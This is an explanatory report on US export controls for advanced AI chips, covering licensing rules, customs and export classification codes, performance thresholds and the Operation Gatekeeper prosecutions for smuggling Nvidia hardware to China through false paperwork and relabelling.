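# AI chip export-control evasion through false customs codes and transshipment, and how enforcement agencies share information on it

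## How exports of AI chips are controlled and declared

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and the servers that contain them, mainly to keep both out of China. Some still reach China. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reviews cases in which US prosecutors allege that exporters described chips falsely on export papers, ordered them through front companies (companies that buy in their own name to hide the real buyer) and shipped them through third countries. The largest of these cases involves at least $160 million worth of chips.

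The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has argued that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Defense, Energy and State departments help BIS judge licence applications, Homeland Security's customs officers check and seize shipments at the port, and the Justice Department prosecutes.

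### When an export needs a licence

An exporter finds out whether it needs a licence by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* adds a fifth question, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons proliferation project. Any one of the answers can create a licence requirement.

Each item on BIS's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Some chips and servers belong under other entries, such as one for encryption products, but match the performance of those two categories. They carry the suffix ".z", and the AI chip rules also cover them. Goods not on the list get the catch-all label EAR99. Exporters classify their own goods, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. If they use the wrong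 code, they still need any licence that the right one requires.

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its country of ultimate destination, which may not be the shipment's first stop. The exporter checks the ECCN's reasons for control against a chart of countries. For AI chips, the key group is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The recipient also matters, because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence for goods other buyers could receive without one. For AI chips, BIS also looks at the parent company, so a European subsidiary of a company headquartered in China faces the rules for China. The 2022 controls also covered use, requiring a licence for items meant for supercomputers in China, whoever the buyer was.

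US export controls also apply to some goods outside the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the United States, all US-origin items "wherever located", foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology. The last category matters because factories outside the United States make most advanced chips. A re-export, which means sending goods on from one foreign country to another, may therefore need its own US licence, as may a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country. Morrison Foerster reports that in January 2026 a European company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement with BIS because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List. If licensing covered only the first export,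 a buyer in any uncontrolled country could send the chips on to China without breaking US law.

### The controls since October 2022

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence to export chips above certain technical thresholds to China. It reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant provides enough evidence to justify approval. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by cutting the chip-to-chip link speed of its restricted models from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offering the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS brought those two chips under control as well by setting limits based on total processing performance (a score for computing speed) and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls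 and China* (2025) reports that in 2025 BIS first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved its sale to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a licensing system for AI chips that covered most of the world. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied, in particular the one that had covered Chinese-headquartered companies since 17 November 2023, wherever they took delivery. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

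The other was the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended it within six weeks, during trade talks with China. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted that it would return automatically unless BIS delayed or revised it again.

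On 15 January 2026, BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some AI chips. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case when these chips are shipped from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. Foreign-made chips therefore have to enter the United States before going on to China or Macau, and President Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on them the day before the rule took effect. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

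The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with remote access, the rental of computing power in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on "super intelligence" (SI) chips, the term US rules of late 2026 use for AI. An exporter now needs a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. At the January ceiling of 21,000 units per chip, that is about 570 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule finally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and introduces licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

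In December 2026, the legal limits on exporting an AI chip depend on the chip's route and the buyer's parent company as much as on the chip itself. If an exporter wants to ship an H200 from California to a company in Shanghai, BIS will consider the application on its merits. BIS presumes denial if the H200 is already in Malaysia and its owner wants to send it to the same company, or if the buyer is that company's subsidiary in Germany. For chips above the January ceiling, BIS presumes denial in all three cases.

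### From chip designer to data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways for a chip to reach its user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors and resellers. The longest supply chains cause investigators the most trouble. The account below follows one server through such a chain in an ordinary sale, though what each firm knows will vary from sale to sale.

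The designer knows what the chip is, including its ECCN. It sells the chip to a server builder, which installs it in a machine, gives the machine a serial number and knows who ordered it. The buyer may be a distributor. The few large distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely sell to end customers, so the builder may not know who will use the server. The distributor sells to a reseller, one of many mostly small firms around the world. The reseller talks to the customer and is often the first firm in the chain to hear directly what the machine is for, or at least what the customer claims it is for.

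A freight forwarder, the company that arranges transport, knows the route, the weight and the delivery address, but normally learns what is in the boxes from whoever hired it. The operator of the destination data centre knows which machines are in its racks and whether any never arrived.

The firms that know the most about the chips thus tend to know the least about who uses them. BIS cannot easily fill this gap from its own files because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, licence applications and export filings record how many chips have been sent to a buyer over time, not how many the buyer has now. The general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep an inventory, though a special class of pre-approved data centres must keep one and report twice a year. An auditor could trace a sample of chips through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts, but Avellar and Grunewald rate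 such checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge documents and following every chip through every resale would be unworkable.

### The export declaration

Most commercial shipments out of the United States require a declaration, called the Electronic Export Information (EEI), filed in the government's Automated Export System. Whatever their value, all exports that need a licence also need an EEI, as do items on the control list that are going to China, with narrow exceptions. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* counts Hong Kong as China for this purpose. The filer normally submits the EEI before the goods leave.

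The exporter or its agent, often the freight forwarder, files the EEI and must be in the United States when filing. In a "routed" export, the foreign buyer appoints the agent. The buyer can also agree in writing to take over responsibility for determining whether the goods need a licence. The US seller must then, on request, give the buyer's side the correct ECCN or enough technical information to determine it.

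| Field | What the filer enters for an AI server |
|---|---|
| Parties | Names and addresses, including the consignee who is to receive the goods |
| Destination | The country of ultimate destination |
| Commodity code | A US statistical or tariff number, built on the international HS code that customs authorities use |
| Description | The goods in the control list's own terms, with ".z" first where that suffix applies |
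| Quantity and value | How many units, and what they are worth |
| ECCN | 4A090, or another entry with the .z suffix |
| Licence authority | A licence number, the symbol of a licence exception, or "No License Required" |

BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all read these filings, which the government does not publish. Census uses them for trade statistics and BIS for enforcement. The system generally rejects an entry whose fields contradict each other, for example when the stated licence exception does not cover the stated destination.

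The EEI is legally a statement to the US government that the transaction took place as described. A false entry can be a violation in itself, separate from any failure to obtain a licence. The filer is responsible for the EEI's accuracy unless it can show that it reasonably relied on information from others. This exception protects an honest forwarder but not the exporter who supplied the false information, because hiring an agent does not in itself relieve anyone of responsibility.

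Export declarations have two weaknesses for investigators. The first is that a filing marked "No License Required" rests on the exporter's own classification, whereas officials can check a filing with a licence number against the terms of the licence BIS issued. The second, probably more serious, is that re-exporters and firms exporting from abroad do not file an EEI at all. The US record therefore covers only the first leg of the journey, and investigators need foreign customs records or the companies' own papers for the rest.

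### When a seller answers for a later buyer

A seller's liability for what happens after a sale depends mostly on "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, it includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will be true, and BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. Nobody may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and the ban also covers related shipping, financing and servicing.

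BIS sets out a procedure for this. A seller first looks for "red flags", circumstances that suggest the goods may be going somewhere they should not. The published list includes a customer with little or no business background, a customer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and an order for advanced computing items whose ultimate owner is unclear. If there are no red flags, the seller may take the customer's word and has no general duty to investigate. If there are any, the seller must ask about them and can proceed with the sale if the explanation is good. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait. Telling sales staff not to ask about end use is no defence, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

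Publishing enforcement findings therefore has a legal effect as well as an educational one. Once BIS has described a pattern of diversion, a seller who sees the same pattern will find it harder to argue that nothing looked wrong.

BIS applied this standard to Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design tools. In July 2025 it alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that one of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers had found the link and worked to drop the customer, but the company kept exporting to an associated entity. BIS charged those later exports as dealing with knowledge of a violation. Cadence pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case, and Miller & Chevalier put the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. Another BIS settlement that year also relied on "reason to know". *From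 Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), on the NYU blog, describes this as an escalation in how BIS uses the definition.

Cadence had warning signs in its own files, but a chip designer three sales removed from the final user often will not have them. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what distributors and resellers do with the chips unless they have knowledge of a planned diversion. Some members of Congress have criticised Nvidia for not doing more to stop diversion through third markets, but the Congressional Research Service observes that the knowledge standard limits firms' liability for the end use of their exports. A foreign reseller who diverts the chips is liable under US law. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own, while a criminal case needs an indictment and, if the reseller stays abroad, another government willing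 to extradite.

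## What a customs code says about a chip, and what it leaves out

An export declaration for an AI server has two classification numbers, the HS code and the ECCN. Customs authorities use the HS code to set duties and count trade, so it depends on the type of goods. The ECCN for an AI chip depends mainly on how fast the chip can compute. An officer who has only the HS code may know that a crate holds computer parts, but not whether exporting them requires a licence.

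### The structure of an HS code

The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System, a set of customs codes that more than 200 countries and economies use to classify goods. In the code 8471.50, for example, the first two digits are the chapter, and chapter 84 covers machinery, including computers. The first four digits are the heading, and heading 8471 covers "automatic data processing machines" (the tariff's name for computers) and their units. All six digits are the subheading, which in this case covers processing units. The current edition has 5,612 subheadings for all traded goods, so many of them are broad.

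Countries may add their own digits. The United States uses ten in total, and the full US number for an AI server is 8471.50.0150. Customs officers elsewhere would recognise only the first six.

Whoever classifies the goods must apply a fixed set of interpretive rules in order, starting with the wording of the headings and the legal notes that go with them. A catch-all heading for "other" goods is available only if nothing more specific fits. For AI hardware, four subheadings matter most:

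| Form of the hardware | Subheading | What the subheading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that are processors or controllers |
| Board or other part | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers |
| Separate computer unit | 8471.80 | Units of computers that have no subheading of their own |
| Server or rack of servers | 8471.50 | Processing units |

A chip can be classified under several HS codes on its way to a data centre, even though its computing power stays the same. It leaves the packaging plant as an integrated circuit, becomes part of a board and ends up inside a server.

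Even specialists get customs codes wrong. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a note by the law firm White & Case on the January 2026 chip tariff, describes 8471.50 as a subheading for parts and accessories, but the official text covers processing units.

### How US customs has classified AI hardware

An importer who is unsure of a code can ask US customs for a ruling. Customs bases the ruling on the importer's own description of the goods, and the ruling holds only if that description is accurate.

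Complete machines are fairly easy to classify. Ruling N359764, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), concerns the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 compute trays with four graphics processors each. The importer, Pegatron, proposed 8471.50.0150, and the agency agreed with little discussion because Pegatron was mainly asking about origin and trade preferences. A tray on its own also falls under 8471.50, so a tray with four graphics processors has the same six-digit code as a rack with 72.

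Three days later, *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2026) assigned the same ten-digit code to a Dell PowerEdge R7625, which the importer had described as a server for databases and data processing. So even the full US code does not distinguish a rack of AI processors from a machine that might run a company's payroll. Trade names are no more reliable. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) classified one "server rack" under 8471.70, the code for storage units, because it stored data on tape.

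Disagreements over the right code start when a product is imported without some of its parts. In 2022 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers requested a ruling for SambaNova Systems, an AI accelerator maker that was importing an accelerator chassis without its processors, memory or interface cards. SambaNova proposed 8473.30.1180, the US code for certain printed circuit assemblies. In ruling N328251, *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), U.S. Customs and Border Protection chose 8473.30.5100, for other computer parts, because a chassis with fans, power supplies and several boards is more than a circuit assembly.

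The two sides agreed on the international code but disagreed on the US digits that follow it. Customs added, however, that a working accelerator would have met the legal conditions for a computer unit, which would point to heading 8471. Customs treated the machine as a different article because it had no processors. Under export controls, any licence requirement for the processors applies whether they travel inside the chassis or separately.

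Another importer asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection to classify servers that had a motherboard, case and power supply but no processor or memory. It wanted 8471.50.0150, a code for processing units, and cited the agency's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019), which had applied that code to what the importer said was the same motherboard on its own. The agency refused to use the code for the servers.

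Customs gave much less explanation in ruling N352984, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). The product was a box containing an Nvidia RTX 5090 that plugs into a laptop or desktop and speeds up games, 3D modelling and AI work. Customs put it in 8473.30.5100, quoting the wording of the subheading but giving no other reasoning. It isn't obvious why a complete external graphics processor counts as a part when the SambaNova ruling treated a complete external accelerator as a computer unit. The two rulings also put a powerful graphics processor and an accelerator chassis that cannot compute under the same ten-digit code.

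With cryptocurrency mining machines, the more basic question was what counts as a computer. In 2017 Giga Watt imported mining machines that each contained eight Nvidia GTX 1060 gaming cards. Customs classified them under 8543.70.99, a catch-all code for electrical machines. The company's insurer protested that they were computers or, failing that, parts of computers.

To count as a computer under tariff law, a machine must store its program and data, let the user program it freely, do the arithmetic the user specifies, and run programs that can change their own execution by logical decision without human help. In ruling H310388, *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3029-18-100036; Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020), U.S. Customs and Border Protection found that the miners were not freely programmable because their owners could not install or remove applications. It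 had earlier reached the same view of the PlayStation 2, but it accepted the Palm organiser as a computer. Customs also found that the miners weren't parts of computers, because they worked independently after setup, and it denied the protest.

### The trade court on Nvidia's mining boards

The condition on free programming came up again in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026), slip opinion 26-4 of the US Court of International Trade. Atlas Power, a large cryptocurrency miner, had imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards from China in late 2021. Customs classified them under 8473.30.1180 and charged the extra 25% duty on Chinese goods. Atlas accepted the code but wanted a refund under exclusions for certain circuit assemblies with the same code, including graphics boards.

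In court, the government's lawyers argued that the boards belonged under a different code, 8543.90.68, a residual number for parts of electrical machines, which would have put them outside the exclusions. The importer defended the classification that customs had made.

Judge Lisa Wang had to decide whether the boards were parts or accessories, whether the machines they served were computers, and whether the boards were used solely or principally with such machines. A CMP 170HX works only when connected to a machine with a central processor, so she readily found that it was a part. The parties disputed whether Atlas's servers were computers. The government argued that they ran a custom version of Linux that could only mine cryptocurrency, but its own expert had testified that the owner could replace that operating system with another. Wang held that the servers were computers and that 8473.30.1180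 was the correct customs code for the boards.

Atlas still lost the refund because the exclusions for graphics boards covered those that display images or improve a computer's graphics, and Nvidia had deliberately disabled those functions in the CMP 170HX. Wang also rejected Atlas's claim under a third exclusion, for unfinished logic boards.

Wang cited the boards' speed as evidence that the servers accepted new software, since Nvidia had sent Atlas faster firmware after a complaint. The speed itself had little bearing on the classification. Giga Watt's miners and Atlas's boards both mined cryptocurrency with Nvidia processors, but they were classified in different chapters of the tariff. The classification depended partly on whether the owner could change the software, which an officer can't tell by opening a crate.

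An HS code that looks wrong is weak evidence of dishonesty, because customs officers, importers and government lawyers can choose different headings for the same board, often when the choice affects the duty owed. But these were disputes about law. Wang found no real disagreement about what the boards physically were, and Giga Watt's insurer told customs that the machines were miners full of graphics cards. This is different from using a code to hide what is in the box, which the next section covers.

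### The performance test behind the ECCN

The ECCN for an AI chip rests on its total processing performance (TPP). When BIS adopted this score in October 2023, it also rewrote the main entry, 3A090, as simpler paragraphs .a and .b, according to Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

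$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Neural networks consist largely of this operation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Multiplying the operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet by the number of bits in each input therefore usually gives the same result.

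Multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different levels of precision on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. BIS uses the highest score if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, and adds up the scores if it has several processing units.

Manufacturers' data sheets often give the speed a chip reaches with "sparse" data, where it can skip many of the zeros. For Nvidia's recent chips, this is twice the speed with ordinary, "dense" data, which is the figure BIS uses.

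BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) This brings in smaller chips that are efficient for their size, which a buyer could use in larger numbers. A chip meets the numerical test if it fits any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
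| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Whether a chip is controlled also depends on whether its maker designs or markets it for data centres. If the maker does neither, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both paragraphs. A chip at 4,800 or above is still controlled, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception.

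These thresholds appear to have survived the rule of November 2026, since Morrison Foerster lists no change to the performance limits.

### Four boards compared

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to work out the scores. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparse data for the fastest version of the H100, a data-centre processor. Halving that to 1,979 and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has an advertised figure of 1,321 trillion, and the same calculation gives a TPP of 5,284, just above the limit.

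| Board | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 660.5 | 5,284 | 609 | 8.7 | Yes, though a licence exception may apply |
| RTX 4080 | 390 | 3,120 | 379 | 8.2 | No, because it is a gaming product below 4,800 |
| RTX 4060 | 121 | 968 | 159 | 6.1 | No |

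Strictly, 3A090 describes the chip, but the same performance test applies to the board that carries it.

The RTX 4060 is too slow for the control to apply. The RTX 4080's scores satisfy the second row of the thresholds table, and it is uncontrolled only because Nvidia sells it for gaming. A data-centre board with the same scores would be controlled, so a laboratory measurement alone could not establish the RTX 4080's status.

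By Wang's reasoning, all four boards probably belong under 8473.30, because none of them works until someone connects it to a computer. A customs record with that code, a quantity and a weight could describe either a pallet of H100s or a pallet of RTX 4060s. The declared value might distinguish the two, if it is accurate.

The export declaration also has no field for a chip's performance, although licence applicants must state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A customs officer has to look up the model number in a data sheet and trust that the number is right. For licensed sales to China, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to confirm the exporter's figures for TPP, memory bandwidth and the speed of the chip's external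 links.

Factories that make chips for other firms have a similar problem, because they may not know how well a customer's design performs. BIS tells them to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. They can rebut the presumption with, for example, a performance statement from a BIS-approved designer, or evidence that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

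### Controls that use HS codes

A government could avoid the gap between the two systems by writing its export controls in HS codes, and several have done so for Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List, which identifies 50 kinds of goods by six-digit code. Many are parts that investigators found in Russian weapons, and processors under 8542.31 are in the top tier. The list is guidance for companies and customs services on which goods to watch most closely, while the legal licence requirements are in each government's own rules. BIS's rules for Russia also use HS codes, and since May 2023 they have covered all of chapters 84, 85 and 90, which include every subheading discussed above.

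The main advantage of a control list based on HS codes is that border officials can apply it without testing a chip or finding its data sheet. A customs officer in a third country may never have seen an ECCN but works with HS codes every day, and analysts can search trade data for the same codes. An HS-based control also removes the incentive to design a chip just below a performance limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, because the code covers processors regardless of their speed.

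The drawback of an HS-based control is its breadth. Requiring a licence for everything under 8471.50 would cover the Dell database server along with the GB300 rack, and doing the same for 8473.30 would cover the cheapest graphics card on the market. That is tolerable for Russia, because the governments concerned want to stop most of this trade anyway. It would work poorly for China, because the United States still wants ordinary trade in computers with it. BIS has even opened a route for the H200 while keeping faster chips out, and no six-digit code could separate the two. An HS-based control would also make the disputes over parts, units and machines matter more, since the right heading could then decide whether an exporter needs a licence as well as how much duty an importer pays.

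The 25% chip tariff of January 2026 combines customs codes with performance thresholds. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* explains that the tariff applies only if a product falls under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and also meets a performance specification. JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* reports that one specified band covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, with memory bandwidth starting at 4,500 gigabytes per second. The official fact sheet names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the targets. Officers can use the codes to narrow down which shipments to check, then use the performance figures to decide which products owe the tariff. Export controls could use the same design, but officers would still need a reliable performance figure for every shipment.

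Declaring a different HS code does not change whether an export needs a licence under any of these systems. For AI chips, that depends on the chip, its destination, its recipient and its use. Under the Russia rules, it depends on the code that correctly describes the goods, even if the exporter declared another. An exporter who declares the wrong heading for a shipment of H100s still needs the same licence, whether the error was honest or deliberate, but a deliberate error is also a false statement to the government.

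## False codes and false descriptions on export papers

HS code laundering means knowingly declaring controlled goods under a false HS code or description to pass them off as uncontrolled and evade an export control. Knowingly using a wrong code to save duty on imported furniture is customs fraud, but it isn't HS code laundering because it evades no export control.

A false HS code does not change the licence requirement for AI chips. It helps the exporter only by making a filing marked "No License Required" look plausible.

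### The offences

US law has no offence called HS code laundering. BIS agent Christopher O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement behind one of the arrests described below, summarises three laws that can apply:

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, 18 USC 554 | Knowingly exporting goods contrary to any US law, or knowingly helping to buy, hide or move them beforehand | 10 years |
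| False export information, 13 USC 305 | Knowingly filing false or misleading export information, or knowingly failing to file | 5 years |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 USC 4819 | Violating the export regulations, for example by exporting without a required licence, or conspiring to do so | 20 years |

The Department of Justice listed the 10- and 20-year maximums in a chip case in Tampa, Florida. The five-year figure comes from Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

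Only the law on export information is specifically about what the filer declares. A person can break the other two laws even if the HS code is accurate, and prosecutors may prefer to bring charges under them because they carry longer sentences. A false code is still useful evidence for those charges because it suggests that the exporter knew the shipment was illegal.

### Practices that look similar

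| Practice | What is false or hidden | How it differs from HS code laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misclassification | The code | The filer believes the code is right |
| Designing a product to fit a tariff line | Nothing | The code correctly describes the product |
| Undervaluation | The price | The code can be correct |
| False origin | The country of manufacture | The code can be correct |
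| False ECCN | The export control classification | The HS code can be correct |
| Physical concealment | The goods themselves, behind other cargo, packaging or labels | It can happen without any declaration |

Honest misclassification is hard to distinguish from deliberate false coding because specialists disagree about the right heading for the same board. Investigators therefore need evidence of what the filer knew. Redesigning a product to meet export limits is easier to distinguish from evasion. When Nvidia slowed the links on its chips to make the A800, it sold a different product and described it truthfully. It would have been evading the controls through a false description if it had shipped the faster chip under the A800's name.

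A false ECCN is the most direct lie of the six because it misstates the item's export-control classification. One shipment can involve several of these practices.

In June 2023, Hong Kong customs officers seized integrated circuits declared as wood pulp. The false description was unlikely to be an accident, but its aim is less clear. Most integrated circuits need no export licence, and traders also misdeclare electronics to avoid import taxes, so the seizure counts as HS code laundering only if the chips were controlled and the shipper was trying to avoid that control. This case was also closer to physical concealment than the American case below, since anyone who opened a package would have seen that it contained no pulp.

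### Operation Gatekeeper

US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The charges against them are allegations, and both have pleaded not guilty.

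#### Hsu's guilty plea

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and "unlawful export activities". KEDT (2025), a Texas public radio station, described the second charge as "unlawful export of information". That charge appears to be the five-year offence in the table above, which concerns false information on exports, not the export of secrets.

The Wire China gives the fullest account of the plea agreement. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware to other companies. His first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight of the chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

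The next order was for 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time Hsu told Lenovo the end user was an AI company in Thailand, although a Hong Kong logistics firm had paid the deposit. BIS agents stopped part of this order in Atlanta in February 2025. Court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* mention "incorrect and misclassified shipping information" on that shipment. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of taking part, and the company says Hsu deceived it.

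The $160 million includes chips that never left the country. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) gives the exact total as $160,815,000 for 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, an average of about $22,900 per chip. O'Neill says only that a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, bought at least $60 million worth of chips from its supplier. At that average price, $60 million would buy about 2,600 chips. Agents intercepted some of these chips.

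It is less certain how much Hsu has admitted about false descriptions. The Justice Department states as fact in its national release that he and others falsified shipping papers and misclassified the goods. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas puts "allegedly" before the same claim in its own release, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. His plea to the export-information charge suggests he admitted some false filing, but that law also covers failing to file. The false end users he gave Lenovo are better documented.

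#### The allegations against Gong

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu sent chips through warehouses in the New York area. O'Neill alleges that Gong, who owned a Brooklyn technology company, hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels at the warehouses with ones carrying the name SANDKYAN. Agents found no company or brand of that name. The workers got their instructions in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses".

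On 10 May 2025, agents learned of pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went there and watched two men change the labels. One of the men said this was for "export purposes". The next day, agents found boxes marked "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan", with new serial numbers and product codes, and took the goods away.

They also looked up the export filings of the shipping company that handled the next stage. Since 12 March, it had been declaring goods as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". Each filing was marked "no license required", had a blank ECCN field, and listed an air freight facility near Toronto as the destination. A bill of lading for another three pallets of "adapter groups" named the Hong Kong logistics firm as the recipient. O'Neill believes those pallets held Nvidia chips, but he infers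 this from the matching descriptions because the pallets had already gone.

#### The allegations against Yuan

Yuan ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. In a separate *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Tyler Fox (2025) alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy around 21 May, after agents had removed the goods. The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million for their return.

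The buyers wanted to see the goods before paying, and Yuan allegedly helped arrange an inspection. On 27 May, six inspectors opened the boxes while undercover agents watched. The $1 million then arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. Three lorries came for the cargo the next morning, and BIS agents openly detained it. It included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 servers, and Fox values the full cargo at about $30.3 million. The government says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash across the operation.

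Fox also alleges that Yuan discussed giving BIS a false account of who owned the goods. Some of the messages Fox quotes could be read in Yuan's favour. In one, Yuan asked what the Hong Kong firm had to do with the goods and said that any response should be "based on the facts". In another, he warned that changing the documents would look "quite obvious", which could be advice against lying or worry about getting caught. Yuan also stopped an employee from putting false labels on a later shipment. The employee, who was cooperating with agents, thought Yuan was afraid the labels would look suspicious.

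Neither complaint accuses Gong or Yuan of personally filling in a false export declaration. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle and Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA, so they can rely on false papers that other alleged conspirators prepared. The contact named on the Canadian shipments worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

#### The court proceedings

The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. He had agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. In early 2026, The Wire China reported that Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December, covers five chip prosecutions. It mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't identify the cases in which they occurred. It still describes the relabelling as an allegation.

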